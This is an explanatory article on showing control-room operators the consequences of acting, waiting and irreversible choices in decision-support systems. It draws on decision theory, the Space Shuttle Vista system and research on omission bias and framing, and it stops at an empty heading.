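# Showing operators the consequences of action and inaction in automated decision support

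## What it means to show the consequences of a decision

A decision-support system is a computer system that informs or advises a person but leaves the decision to them. Pilots, ships' engineers and control-room staff in power stations and chemical plants use these systems. They are operators, people who run a technical system and decide what to do when part of it fails. A decision-support system may only report what has gone wrong, or it may also recommend a response. Some systems also show what will probably happen if the operator acts, what will happen if the operator does not, and whether the operator can undo the action. Consequence disclosure means giving operators this information before they choose.

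### One recommendation, two faults

Suppose an island gets its electricity from two diesel generators, A and B. A bearing on A is hot and getting hotter. A few minutes earlier, a leak emptied the compressed-air tanks used to start the engines. The operator's screen shows a recommendation to shut down A. If the hot bearing were the only problem, this would be good advice, because the operator could stop the engine before the bearing seized, find the cause and restart it. But without compressed air, A cannot restart until someone repairs the leak and refills the tanks, which takes about six hours, and B cannot supply the whole island alone.

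The screen could hold five kinds of information about this.

| Kind of information | What the screen could show |
|---|---|
| System state | Bearing on A at 96 °C and rising; starting-air pressure zero |
| Diagnosis | Partly blocked oil supply to the bearing; leak in the air line |
| Recommendation | Shut down A |
| Reason for the recommendation | Bearing temperature above the 95 °C limit |
| Predicted consequence | If A stops: no restart for about six hours, and B overloads unless a third of the island loses power. If A runs on at full load: the bearing seizes in about 40 minutes and A is out for weeks |

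Reasons and consequences are easy to confuse. The temperature limit explains where the advice came from, but an operator who knows the limit still doesn't know that A will not start again. Some reasons do contain a prediction, as in "shut down A to save the bearing". That prediction covers only what happens if the operator ignores the advice, but consequence disclosure must also cover what happens if the operator follows it.

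The distinction also matters for interpreting experiments. Researchers use "transparency" to mean how far a system shows its current state, its reasoning and the outcomes it predicts. An experiment that compares a transparent display with a plain one may therefore change several rows of the table at once. If it does, and people decide better with the transparent display, we can't tell which change caused the improvement.

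Inaction also has consequences. An operator may decide to leave A running, or may still be reading the manual when the bearing seizes. A display that shows the harm from shutting down but not the harm from waiting could push operators towards waiting for no good reason.

An action is irreversible if the operator cannot undo it in the time that matters, or can do so only at great cost. This depends heavily on the circumstances, so an action can become irreversible in the middle of a shift. For example, an operator who stops diesel engine A can easily restart it if the air tanks are full, but must wait six hours if they are empty. That delay matters a great deal if the hospital needs the power, but much less if a third engine is already running or if engine B can meet demand on a mild night. A contractor might fly in a portable compressor within two hours, but at a high price.

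A seized bearing is harder to reverse than a shutdown, but that doesn't settle the choice either. Running A at reduced load might keep both options open for a while, and decision theory gives a way to calculate the value of that delay.

### Why procedures fail when faults combine

In a multiple-failure situation, two or more faults are present together, and the remedy for one may worsen another. Written procedures are poorly suited to this, partly because there are too many combinations of faults to cover. A plant with a procedure for each of 50 faults would need another 1,225 to cover every pair and 19,600 to cover every set of three, even ignoring the order in which the faults occur. Nobody will write all those procedures, so the operator falls back on instructions that were each written on the assumption that the rest of the plant works.

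That assumption is false on the island. The standard response to a hot bearing is to stop the engine, but the sensible response to lost starting air is to keep every running engine running. Each is right on its own, but the operator cannot do both. The bearing procedure also assumes that a restart is available as a backup, and the air leak has removed that option. If the operator stops A and B overloads, pumps all over the island will trip and set off their own alarms. The air leak alarm will then be one among dozens, even though the leak is what makes the shutdown dangerous. Two faults can also produce a mixture of symptoms that fits no documented diagnosis.

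The difficulty is probably greatest where operators have the least freedom to depart from written procedures. Nuclear crews, for example, follow highly prescriptive procedures in an emergency, according to *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994), a study for the US nuclear regulator.

### Giving operators the designer's knowledge

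Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, argued against relying on more and better procedures. In their account, the designer, the automatic control system and the operators control an industrial plant together. The designer takes part through decisions made years earlier, in the form of automatic controls, training and instructions. Since no designer can foresee every disturbance, the operator has to complete the design on the spot, as "the designer's representative on site".

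Rasmussen and Goodstein argued that requiring operators to follow instructions to the letter is unreliable. Designers work out countermeasures for typical events, such as a small or a large pipe break, and leave operators to decide which event they are facing. But real events vary more than these categories do, and the equipment available for a response depends on maintenance schedules and on mistakes during repairs. Operators therefore have to treat instructions as recommended practice and adapt them, which requires knowing what the designer assumed. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, some designers favoured procedures based on symptoms, which also guide the operator through the diagnosis. Rasmussen and Goodstein thought that these procedures risked "trivial answers in frequent situations and wrong answers in rare events", and that operators would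 lose confidence in them.

They wanted designers to hand over their models of the plant and the computing power to use them. The computer would check measurements against one another and against physical laws such as the conservation of mass and energy. It would locate where the plant departs from its intended state and display the result neutrally, without recommending an action. For planning, it would show which combinations of working equipment could still deliver a function the plant needs.

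They arrange this knowledge in levels, with purposes at the top, functions below them and physical equipment at the bottom. The level above gives the reason for each item, and the level below gives the means of achieving it. On the island, the purpose is to keep the hospital and the waterworks supplied, the function is to have enough generating capacity, and the equipment includes two engines and some air tanks. In a major disturbance, Rasmussen and Goodstein would have the operator start at the top with the overall consequences for safety and production, then look for ways to rearrange functions and equipment, and generally leave the root cause until last. This operator would ask what losing A would do to the island before asking what is wrong with the bearing.

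The paper argues its case without an experiment to support it. It concedes that some events are too fast or too serious to leave to people, so designers will automate the response. It also concedes that richer displays give operators the extra work of finding the right display or asking the right question. It expects that real systems will have to combine all the approaches.

Consequence disclosure adopts part of this programme. It gives the operator a finished prediction, whereas Rasmussen and Goodstein emphasised the means of working one out. It can also appear beside a recommendation, which their neutral displays left out. Their argument against stored advice applies equally to stored predictions. If the island's designer had written "restart possible within ten minutes" into the shutdown screen, the prediction would have been correct for years but wrong on the day operators needed it.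 A useful prediction here has to be based on the present state of the plant, including the air tanks.

### Confidence, trust and reliance

Confidence is how sure the operator is that the decision is right. Trust is the operator's attitude towards the system. Reliance is acting on the system's advice, and an observer can see and count these actions. Reliance is appropriate when the operator follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

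Trust and reliance often go together, but people also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload or avoid a risk, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. The operator on the island may distrust the screen and still follow it, because 40 minutes is too short to work out anything better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), questionnaire scores for reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately (r = 0.425) with how often people took its advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and similarly concluded that ratings of trust or confidence do not necessarily show whether people are relying on advice appropriately.

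Counting behaviour can also mislead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the island's operators train on a simulator and receive 20 recommendations, 14 right and 6 wrong. They use the old display first, then a new one with a comparable set of recommendations.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 10 | 12 |
| Right advice rejected | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 1 | 5 |
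| Wrong advice rejected | 5 | 1 |
| All advice accepted | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Acceptance rises from 55% to 85%, and a manufacturer could truthfully announce that operators rely on the system more. Correct decisions fall from 75% to 65%. With the old display the operators accepted 71% of the right advice and 17% of the wrong; with the new one they accept 86% and 83%, so they have almost stopped telling the two apart. (The table treats every rejection of wrong advice as a success, which holds only when there are two options. A real operator can reject bad advice and then do something worse.)

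Whether operators rely too much on the new display depends on the test. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support for industrial tasks, lists several in use. One compares how often people accept advice with how often the advice is right. The operators accept 85% of the advice and only 70% of it is right, so by this test their reliance is clearly excessive. Under another, reliance is excessive if people accept wrong advice more often than right advice. The operators accept 83% of wrong advice and 86% of right advice, so they narrowly pass.

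The share of correct decisions can also be misleading. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system whose advice is right 70% of the time. An intervention raises acceptance of the advice from 50% to 90%, and correct decisions rise from 50% to 60%. They rise only because people agree more often with a system that is usually right, and all the advice people still reject is correct.

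Something similar has happened in an experiment with real people, although it did not test consequence disclosure. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with AI advice that was right in 75% of cases. The plainest display gave only the overall advice. The fullest added separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with an explanation for each. People followed 67.8% of the right advice with the plainest display and 77.4% with the fullest, but their rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Overall, correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. The drop in rejections is less certain, because a test across all four displays did not detect a difference on wrong advice. When the researchers analysed the effect of showing the separate verdicts by itself, they did detect a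 drop.

Whether the fuller display was an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Per 100 decisions, people using it accepted about seven more pieces of right advice and two more pieces of wrong advice. If accepting wrong advice does more than about three and a half times as much harm as rejecting right advice, they were better off with the plainest display. That seems unlikely for used cars but quite possible for an engine that will not restart.

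In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) include such costs in the measurement. They define reliance as the probability that a person takes the advice when it differs from the person's own judgement. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and picks whichever judgement has the better expected payoff. Any shortfall from this ideal comes from taking the advice too often or too seldom overall, taking it in the wrong cases, or both.

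A rough version of their method works on the invented table if we assume that an ideal operator spots every wrong recommendation and that all errors are equally serious. The ideal operator accepts 14 recommendations. The operators in the table accepted 11 with the old display, three too few, and 17 with the new one, three too many. Someone who could always tell right recommendations from wrong ones, but had to accept exactly 11 or exactly 17, would make 17 correct decisions in either case. The operators in the table made 15 with the old display and 13 with the new. Accepting too few or too many recommendations therefore accounts for three wrong decisions with each display, and misjudging which ones to accept accounts for two more with the old display and four more with the new.

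Measures like this require knowing what the person would have decided alone. If the operator already meant to shut down A, agreeing with the screen is no evidence of reliance. Many researchers therefore ask for a first answer, show the advice, and ask again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two ratios based on this procedure, each with a perfect score of 1. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

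Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a procedure of this kind. Control room operators seldom write down an answer before they look at the screen, and Schoeffer and colleagues add that people who commit to a first answer may cling to it. Twenty of the 22 also tested novices rather than people who make such decisions for a living.

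## When knowing the consequences should change the choice

All these measures of reliance require a standard for telling good decisions from bad ones. Decision theory provides one that does not depend on the actual outcome. An option's expected loss is the sum of the losses from its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the best option is the one with the smallest expected loss. People depart from this standard, but it shows when a piece of information should change a choice and how much the change is worth.

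### How a lost restart reverses the best choice

In a variation on the island example, the bearing on A looks hot, but the temperature sensor may be failing, and the operator puts the probability of a real fault at 0.6. Shutting A down costs 20 whether or not the fault is real, in units that combine repairs and lost power. Keeping A running costs 100 if the fault is real, because the bearing seizes, and nothing if it is not. The operator can also send someone to check the engine with a handheld thermometer. This would show for certain whether the fault is real, but if it is, the extra running time does another 20 of damage.

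The figures in the first column apply when the compressed-air tanks are full, so A can restart. In the second column, the air leak has removed that backup, and shutting down costs 70.

| Choice | Restart available | No restart |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down now | 20 | 70 |
| Wait for the inspection | 0.6 × (20 + 20) = 24 | 0.6 × (70 + 20) = 54 |
| Never shut down | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 0.6 × 100 = 60 |

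The operator should shut down at once if the tanks are full, despite a 40% chance that nothing is wrong, but wait if they are empty. The evidence about the bearing is the same in both cases, so the operator could not have learned from a better diagnosis that the tanks matter. Telling the operator about one consequence of shutting down reverses the best choice and saves 16.

The leak changes how sure the operator must be that the fault is real before shutting down. If shutting down causes a loss of C and waiting adds D when the fault is real, shutting down now is better than waiting only when the probability of a real fault is above C / (C + D). This threshold is 50% with full tanks and about 78% with empty ones, and the operator's estimate of 60% lies between the two. If nobody is free to inspect the engine, the leak also reverses the choice from shutting down to running on, because the loss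 from shutting down rises from 20 with full tanks to 70 with empty ones, while the expected loss from running on stays at 60.

Many other consequences would not change the choice. With these figures, shutting down now is best if it costs less than 30, and waiting is best between 30 and 80. Above 80, the operator should keep A running whatever the inspection finds. Learning that a shutdown costs 25 rather than 20 might help the operator warn the hospital, but it should not affect the decision about A.

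### When the display is wrong

Suppose the tanks are empty but the screen shows that a restart is available. The operator shuts down and loses 70, when waiting would have lost 54 on average, so the error adds 16 to the expected loss. Now suppose the tanks are full but the screen shows that a restart is impossible. The operator waits, with an expected loss of 24 instead of 20, so the error adds 4.

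One missed leak does as much harm as four false reports. But false reports may be far more common, because the tanks are usually full. Whether the display helps depends on how often each error occurs and what the operator would have done without it.

Suppose the air is gone in 10% of the cases where a bearing alarm sounds. An operator who knows only this figure should always shut down, because waiting is better only when the chance of lost air exceeds 20%. Compared with perfect knowledge, this policy loses an average of 1.6 per alarm (10% of 16). Suppose the operator also has a display that is wrong 10% of the time, whether the tanks are full or empty. The display is worth having, because an operator who always believes it loses an average of only 0.52 per alarm, 0.16 from missed leaks and 0.36 from false reports.

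If the air is gone in only 1% of cases, the same display does harm. Always shutting down now has an expected loss only 0.16 higher than acting with perfect knowledge, while believing the display has one 0.41 higher, nearly all of it from false reports. An operator who knew the error rates would ignore the display, because even after it reports lost air, there is only about an 8% chance that the air is gone. Whether a display that is right 90% of the time improves decisions in a given plant therefore depends partly on how often the air is lost there.

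The size of an error in the predicted cost matters less than whether the error changes the decision. If the screen shows a shutdown cost of 35 when the true cost is 75, the operator waits either way and loses nothing. If it shows 29 when the true cost is 31, the operator makes the wrong choice but loses only 0.4. The largest losses come from large errors that also change the decision, such as showing 20 when the true cost is 70.

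### The value of keeping options open

Economists studied a similar choice in the 1970s, when they asked whether to develop wild land whose value nobody yet knew. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is the classic treatment. Fisher later restated the model in its simplest form in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). A planner can develop a tract of land in the first of two periods or wait until the second, and cannot undo the development. By the second period, the planner will know what the land is worth both developed and wild.

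An OECD chapter on *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with a forest. Left standing, the forest is worth 320 if its benefits turn out high and 60 if they turn out low. Leaving it for now and converting it to farmland later is worth 140 either way. If the odds are even, a planner who has to settle the later use in advance would preserve the forest, for an average of 190. A planner who can wait would preserve it in the good case and convert it in the bad one, for an average of (320 + 140) / 2 = 230. The difference of 40 is the option value, or quasi-option value, of not committing yet. In general, it is the average value of choosing the best option once the outcome is known, minus the highest average value available when choosing in advance. It is never negative, and it does not depend on a dislike of risk.

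Claude Henry also showed in 1974 that people who expect to learn more before their later choices should take a less irreversible position today. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested it in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, and their subjects largely chose as Henry's result predicts.

On the island, waiting has a downside, but it also has option value because the operator may learn something before deciding. We can separate the two by imagining a delay in which the operator learns nothing.

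| Expected loss | Restart available | No restart |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice now, without inspection | 20 (shut down) | 60 (run on) |
| Best choice after a delay, nothing learned | 32 (shut down late) | 60 (run on) |
| Best choice after a delay, fault confirmed or ruled out | 24 | 54 |
| Cost of delay | 12 | 0 |
| Option value | 8 | 6 |

With full tanks, delay loses 12 and the inspection is worth 8, so the operator should act now. With empty tanks, delay loses nothing compared with the best alternative, which is to keep running anyway, and the inspection is worth 6, so the operator should wait. The option value is larger in the case where the operator should not wait, so having option value is not enough to justify waiting.

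*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) gives the exact rule. Committing now is best only if its advantage over never committing exceeds the option value plus the value of being able to commit later without having learned anything. With full tanks, the advantage is 60 − 20 = 40. The option value is 8, and the value of being able to shut down later without having learned anything is 60 − 32 = 28. Their sum is 36, which is less than 40, so the operator should shut down now. Traeger distinguishes this option value from the one Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investment, which Fisher had argued was equivalent. Dixit and Pindyck's version counts only what the chance to wait adds to the best now-or-never choice. It is 0 with full tanks and 6 with empty ones, so it is positive here only when the operator should wait.

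The argument for waiting also assumes that the operator will learn something by waiting. If nobody can inspect the bearing while A is running, delay only adds damage. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the irreversibility effect can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces the new information. An engine that the crew must stop to diagnose is close to that case. Delay can also be irreversible, as the OECD chapter argues about climate policy, where waiting allows irreversible warming even though acting commits money that nobody can recover.

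Operators can sometimes reduce the damage from delay. If running A at reduced load halves the extra damage from 20 to 10, waiting with full tanks has an expected loss of 0.6 × (20 + 10) = 18, compared with 20 for shutting down. Reduced load is then the best choice as long as the lost output is worth less than 2, but a display that listed only "shut down" and "keep running" would omit it.

### Putting a price on delay

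In the island example, waiting takes a fixed time and does a fixed amount of damage, but in an emergency the damage usually grows with each minute of delay. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz and several co-authors worked out how a decision-support system could account for this.

*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) describes Protos, a program that decided how long to keep calculating before recommending a medical treatment. Utility measures how good an outcome is, and the best action is the one with the highest expected utility. An emergency physician estimated how quickly each outcome got worse with delay. The probability of illness needed to justify treatment rises as the benefit of treating a real illness fades. The island example shows the same pattern if we leave out the inspection and compare only shutting down with running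 on. With full tanks, an immediate shutdown is worthwhile if the probability of a real fault is above 20%. After the delay, the probability must be above 25%, because a late shutdown saves less of the bearing.

In one demonstration, Protos had to choose whether to recommend dangerous ventilation therapy for a possible severe breathing problem. It stopped calculating after 20 seconds and recommended against the therapy, as did the completed calculation. When the researchers set a lower penalty for delay, it calculated for 40 seconds and gave the same recommendation. These runs show that the method gives sensible results in a few cases, but they did not test whether it helps doctors.

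Horvitz and Seiver, in *Time-Critical Action* (1997), defined the expected cost of delayed action as the expected utility of the best action now minus that of the best action later. They distinguished urgency, where the loss grows steadily, from a deadline, where delay causes little loss until a certain moment and a great deal after it. They noted that the loss also depends on the "default state of control", meaning what the system does until somebody intervenes. On the island, that might be A at full load or A at reduced load. Calculating the loss to show on a screen therefore requires an assumption about how the plant will run in the meantime. The calculation also assumes that the operator will eventually choose the best action. If the operator might choose wrongly after the delay, the expected loss is higher, and Horvitz and Seiver give a second formula for that case.

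### Vista in Space Shuttle mission control

The delay measure was first used in Vista, a project to help the flight controllers in Houston who monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion. These controllers watched the engines during burns, the firings that changed the Shuttle's orbit or brought it home. Horvitz and Barry write in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (1995) that continuing a burn with a faulty engine could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, while stopping too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean or miss a chance to re-enter.

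Vista used a Bayesian network, a model of how causes and symptoms are linked by probabilities, to calculate the probability of each possible fault from pressures, temperatures and valve positions. The network allowed for broken sensors and for several problems at once. To find an action's expected utility, Vista multiplied the probability of each fault by the utility of taking that action if the fault was present, then added up the results. Horvitz and Barry describe utilities that depended on the fault, the action and how long the fault had lasted. Experts supplied these utilities, expressed partly as the changing probability of ending the mission early or losing the Shuttle.

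*Vista Goes Online*, by Barry, Horvitz and colleagues, describes a second version, Vista-II, that ranked four actions for each engine: continuing the burn, stopping it, or switching to one of two backup configurations. Doing nothing therefore received a score like any other action. The scores also depended on conditions such as whether the burn was critical and how much performance the backup systems could still provide. The same engine fault could lead to different advice after a backup was lost, as on the island. But controllers set these conditions from menus. If a controller did not update the menu after losing a backup, Vista would score the actions as if the backup still worked, which is the 16-point error in the island example.

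The program could also stop updating its probabilities and rankings once the probability of a fault passed a level chosen by the user. The designers included this feature because some faults look convincing at first and then change their symptoms. But a second failure that appeared after the updates stopped would presumably not have changed the advice.

Vista also adjusted how much it displayed. The prototype, described by Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions* (1993), enlarged the panel for an engine when a problem became likely. It listed the possible faults twice, once by probability and once by probability weighted by how harmful a delay would be, so an unlikely fault that needed a fast response could rank higher on the second list.

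Horvitz and Barry later proposed a more exact test of what to show, the expected value of revealed information. The computer finds the action it would choose if a reading were hidden, then uses all the readings to calculate how much worse that action is than the best one. If hiding the reading does not change the action, the reading has no value. For an island operator who would otherwise assume full tanks, a pressure reading of zero is worth 16 and a normal reading is worth nothing. A fuller version subtracts the loss caused by the time people need to read the extra information. Another replaces the ideal decision-maker with a model of what a trainee would believe and do, although Horvitz and Barry worried about the effort of building such models.

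This test depends on what the designers foresaw, which is the weakness Rasmussen and Goodstein saw in written procedures. If the model does not connect the air tanks to the decision about A, the computer will give the pressure reading a value of zero and may leave it off the screen.

Vista used predicted consequences in its calculations but showed controllers little about them. In the terms used for the island's screen, Vista-II offered a diagnosis and a ranked recommendation. Its screen for choosing an action displayed a bar for the relative utility of each one, but did not tell the controller that stopping now would leave the Shuttle short of its target speed. The utilities were also cruder in practice than in theory. Barry and colleagues report that the set then in place reflected the "right response" or "gut feeling" of experienced controllers, although they had also built more detailed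 models that separated damage, mission goals and backup performance.

The propulsion team reviewed the prototype enthusiastically, and Vista-II went into service in 1993. Barry and colleagues wrote that its probabilities and utilities had worked "extremely well during rigorous tests", but gave no figures. By 1995, the new measure of what to display had reached only a prototype of Vista-III, where it highlighted important readings in colour. None of these papers compares controllers' decisions with and without Vista. They provide evidence that engineers could build such a system and that controllers liked it, but not that it improved controllers' choices.

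## How people weigh action, inaction and irreversibility

Many people weigh an engine the operator ruined by acting differently from one the operator ruined by waiting, though an expected-loss calculation counts the two the same. Their choices also depend on how a message words the outcomes, how many separate harms it lists, and whether they can change their minds later. A display of consequences could therefore shift operators' choices in ways the calculation does not account for, and some of those shifts would be mistakes.

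### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over equal or smaller harm caused by acting. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) asked 48 people to imagine an infection with a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A procedure would prevent this but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. The subjects rated treating and not treating as if they were the physician, the patient or a public health official, and then rated versions with the two percentages swapped. Most answers were sensible, but subjects rated the more dangerous option higher in 13% of comparisons when that option was doing nothing, and in only 2% when it was treatment.

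In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) found a larger effect with a different question. They described a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 young children and a vaccine that would prevent it but could itself kill. In one experiment, 20 people gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept for their own child. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept anything up to 9 in 10,000, but the average answer was about 5.5.

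The figure fell when the researchers told subjects that all the vaccine deaths would occur in a susceptible group of 100 in every 10,000 children, and that no test for susceptibility was available. The average was then about 4.4, or 3.2 when the description also explained that a chemical in the body made these children susceptible. Neither detail should matter to a parent, because the child's overall risk is unchanged. A matching detail about children susceptible to the flu had no effect on its own. When subjects read about both groups, the average was 3.7, no higher than with the vaccine detail alone. A further experiment with 30 people gave the same pattern. The vaccine detail made 18 of them less willing to vaccinate and 3 more willing, while the flu detail moved 8 one way and 10 the other.

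This casts doubt on whether a balanced display would remove the bias, since Ritov and Baron's subjects always knew the death rate from the flu and many were still reluctant to vaccinate. But the extra details were unusual because they drew attention to something the parent would like to know and could not find out. Ritov and Baron think that this makes people want to wait for the answer. A screen showing "restart time unknown until leak is located" might also make an operator on the island want to wait, even if the bearing would seize long before anyone found the leak.

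Whether people cause the harm directly seems to matter more than whether they act. Ritov and Baron's subjects accepted about 7.1 deaths per 10,000 when the vaccine sometimes failed to stop the flu, compared with 5.5 when it killed through side effects. Baron and Ritov reached the same conclusion from later data in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (2004). On the island, a blackout would be the direct result of the operator's decision to stop A, whereas the obvious cause of a seized bearing would be the blocked oil supply.

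Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, doubted that the bias was real. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults to decide about vaccination when the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced, and a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate. They also argued that the measures in earlier studies could make people look more opposed to vaccination than they were. Baron and Ritov replied with new data that still showed the bias, but they acknowledged that people differ greatly and that some prefer to act. They considered the bias worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority have it.

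The best-replicated finding in this research is that people tend to judge harm caused by action as morally worse than the same harm allowed by inaction. In Spranca and colleagues' first experiment, 57 students read about a tennis player whose opponent is about to eat a salad dressing that will make him ill. About 65% thought it less immoral to keep quiet than to recommend the dressing. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated this online with 313 people, each of whom read only one version of a scenario, and found a difference of just under half a standard deviation. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found a similar average effect, but with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.77) and some signs that unfavourable results went unpublished. The effect was weaker for decisions, which are what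 operators have to make, than for judgements of morality and blame.

### Regret and blame

People may avoid acting because they expect to regret action more than inaction. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission bias*, retell a scenario by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Paul considers switching his shares to another company, keeps them, and later finds that he would have been $1,200 better off if he had switched. George switches his shares and later finds that he would have been $1,200 better off if he had kept them. Most people think George will feel worse than Paul.

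In that story, inaction also leaves things as they are, but in a failing plant the bearing keeps heating up while the operator hesitates. Ritov and Baron separated inaction from the status quo by writing scenarios in which something would change unless the person acted. Their subjects still preferred inaction and reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that followed from action. A preference for the status quo may add to these effects. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four classic scenarios in two experiments with about 300 people each. In three of the four scenarios, people chose an option more often when the question presented it as the current arrangement.

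But regret does not always favour inaction. Connolly and Reb found that the regret people expected to feel explained their choices better than any general preference for acting or not acting, and that it led some of them to vaccinate. Jamison and colleagues found slightly more regret over inaction than over action, though their scenarios described people who meant to do harm, not people who made honest mistakes.

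If operators choose so as to avoid regret, the outcomes they have read about should affect their choice. A screen that predicts a blackout if A stops gives the operator one vivid outcome to regret. Adding "bearing seizes in about 40 minutes" if it keeps running gives the operator another, and the operator can no longer claim not to have known. This could make operators more willing to act, but it could also make them more anxious about either choice.

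### The same outcome in different words

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a two-thirds chance of everyone dying. The programmes were the same, but only 22% chose the certain option. Many Labs, a 2014 collaboration between psychology laboratories, reproduced the effect at about half its original size.

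Framing also affects moral judgements, but less than the published experiments suggest. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* combines 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and finds an average effect of 0.5 standard deviations, which falls to 0.22 after correcting for unpublished results.

A designer could describe the hot bearing in terms of gains or losses. With full air tanks, the screen could show that shutting down saves 80 of the 100 units at stake, while running on has a 40% chance of saving them all. Or it could show that shutting down loses 20, while running on has a 60% chance of losing 100. If operators behave like the students, more of them will run on after reading the second version. Consequence displays will usually resemble that version, because they are meant to warn. Running on is both the gamble and the passive option, so the loss framing and omission bias would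 both push operators toward it. If acting were the gamble, such as trying an untested valve line-up to avoid a certain small loss, the framing would push them toward acting and omission bias toward doing nothing.

The number of harms on the screen may matter as well. Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to explain why people give different probabilities to different descriptions of the same event. In their theory, people judge how much evidence, or support, they can find for each description. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

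P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support for each. Support can rise when a description lists the parts of an event, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them more vivid. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students put the probability that a death was due to natural causes at 58%. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%.

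Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an operator finds 30 units of support for "shutting down causes serious trouble" and 70 for "it does not". The judged probability of trouble is 30%. If the screen instead lists a failed restart, an overload on B and a loss of water pressure, the operator may find 15, 15 and 10 units of support for them, or 40 in total. The judged probability rises to 40 / (40 + 70), or about 36%, although the plant is in the same state. An equal risk of harm from waiting, described in a single line, would still be judged at 30%, so shutting down would look riskier only because its description is longer.

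Even trained people can judge the same set of possibilities to be more likely when more of them are named. Donald Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave physicians a case of abdominal pain with a short or a long list of possible diagnoses. Physicians with the short list assigned a 50% probability to "none of the above". Those with the long list assigned a total of 69% to the same set of possibilities, some of which their list named. Steven Sloman and colleagues later showed that listing unlikely examples can instead lower the estimate, presumably because people concentrate on those examples.

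If the designer has good probability estimates, showing them would leave less room for this kind of error. It might not remove the effect on choice, since Ritov and Baron's subjects became less willing to vaccinate even though the stated risks had not changed.

### Reversible and irreversible choices

Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, taught photography to 64 students and asked each to give up one of two favourite prints. Only some could swap the prints over the next few days. Those who could not swap came to prefer the print they had kept more strongly than the others did, although only one person asked to swap. Other students, asked to predict their feelings, expected no difference. The main comparison involved only 25 people, and those who knew that the choice was final may have preferred their print because they had chosen it more carefully.

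The second experiment addressed that objection. Sixty students chose between the art posters they had ranked third and fourth, and learned only afterwards whether they could exchange their choice. Fifteen minutes later, students who could not exchange their poster ranked it about 0.7 of a place higher on average than before, while those who could exchange it barely changed its ranking. Gilbert and Ebert then described both versions of the experiment to 89 other people, and 66.3% said they would rather take part in the one that allowed exchanges.

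People wanted the right to exchange one poster for another that they liked about equally, so they may value reversibility more than it is worth. Choosing a poster is very different from running a power station, but the preference for reversible choices is relevant to both. A label such as "cannot be undone" might deter an operator from shutting down more than the option value justifies. The label might also appear only beside the shutdown option, even though continuing to run could cause damage that is also hard to undo, such as a seized bearing.

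Such a label also signals that the decision is important, which could itself cause delay. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* describes seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when waiting cost money and brought no material benefit. This did not happen when one option was clearly better. A display might therefore prevent delay by making the better option obvious, but add to it by only stressing how serious the decision is.

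Reversible choices may also have drawbacks. In *Keeping one's options open* (2011), people who had made a reversible decision had less working memory available afterwards, apparently because they were still thinking about the options. They also felt more regret. An operator who shuts down A with full tanks might still be reconsidering that decision when the air leak needs attention. This is a guess based on laboratory tasks, but a simulator experiment could test it by measuring how quickly operators notice a second fault.

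### Imagining an action before taking it

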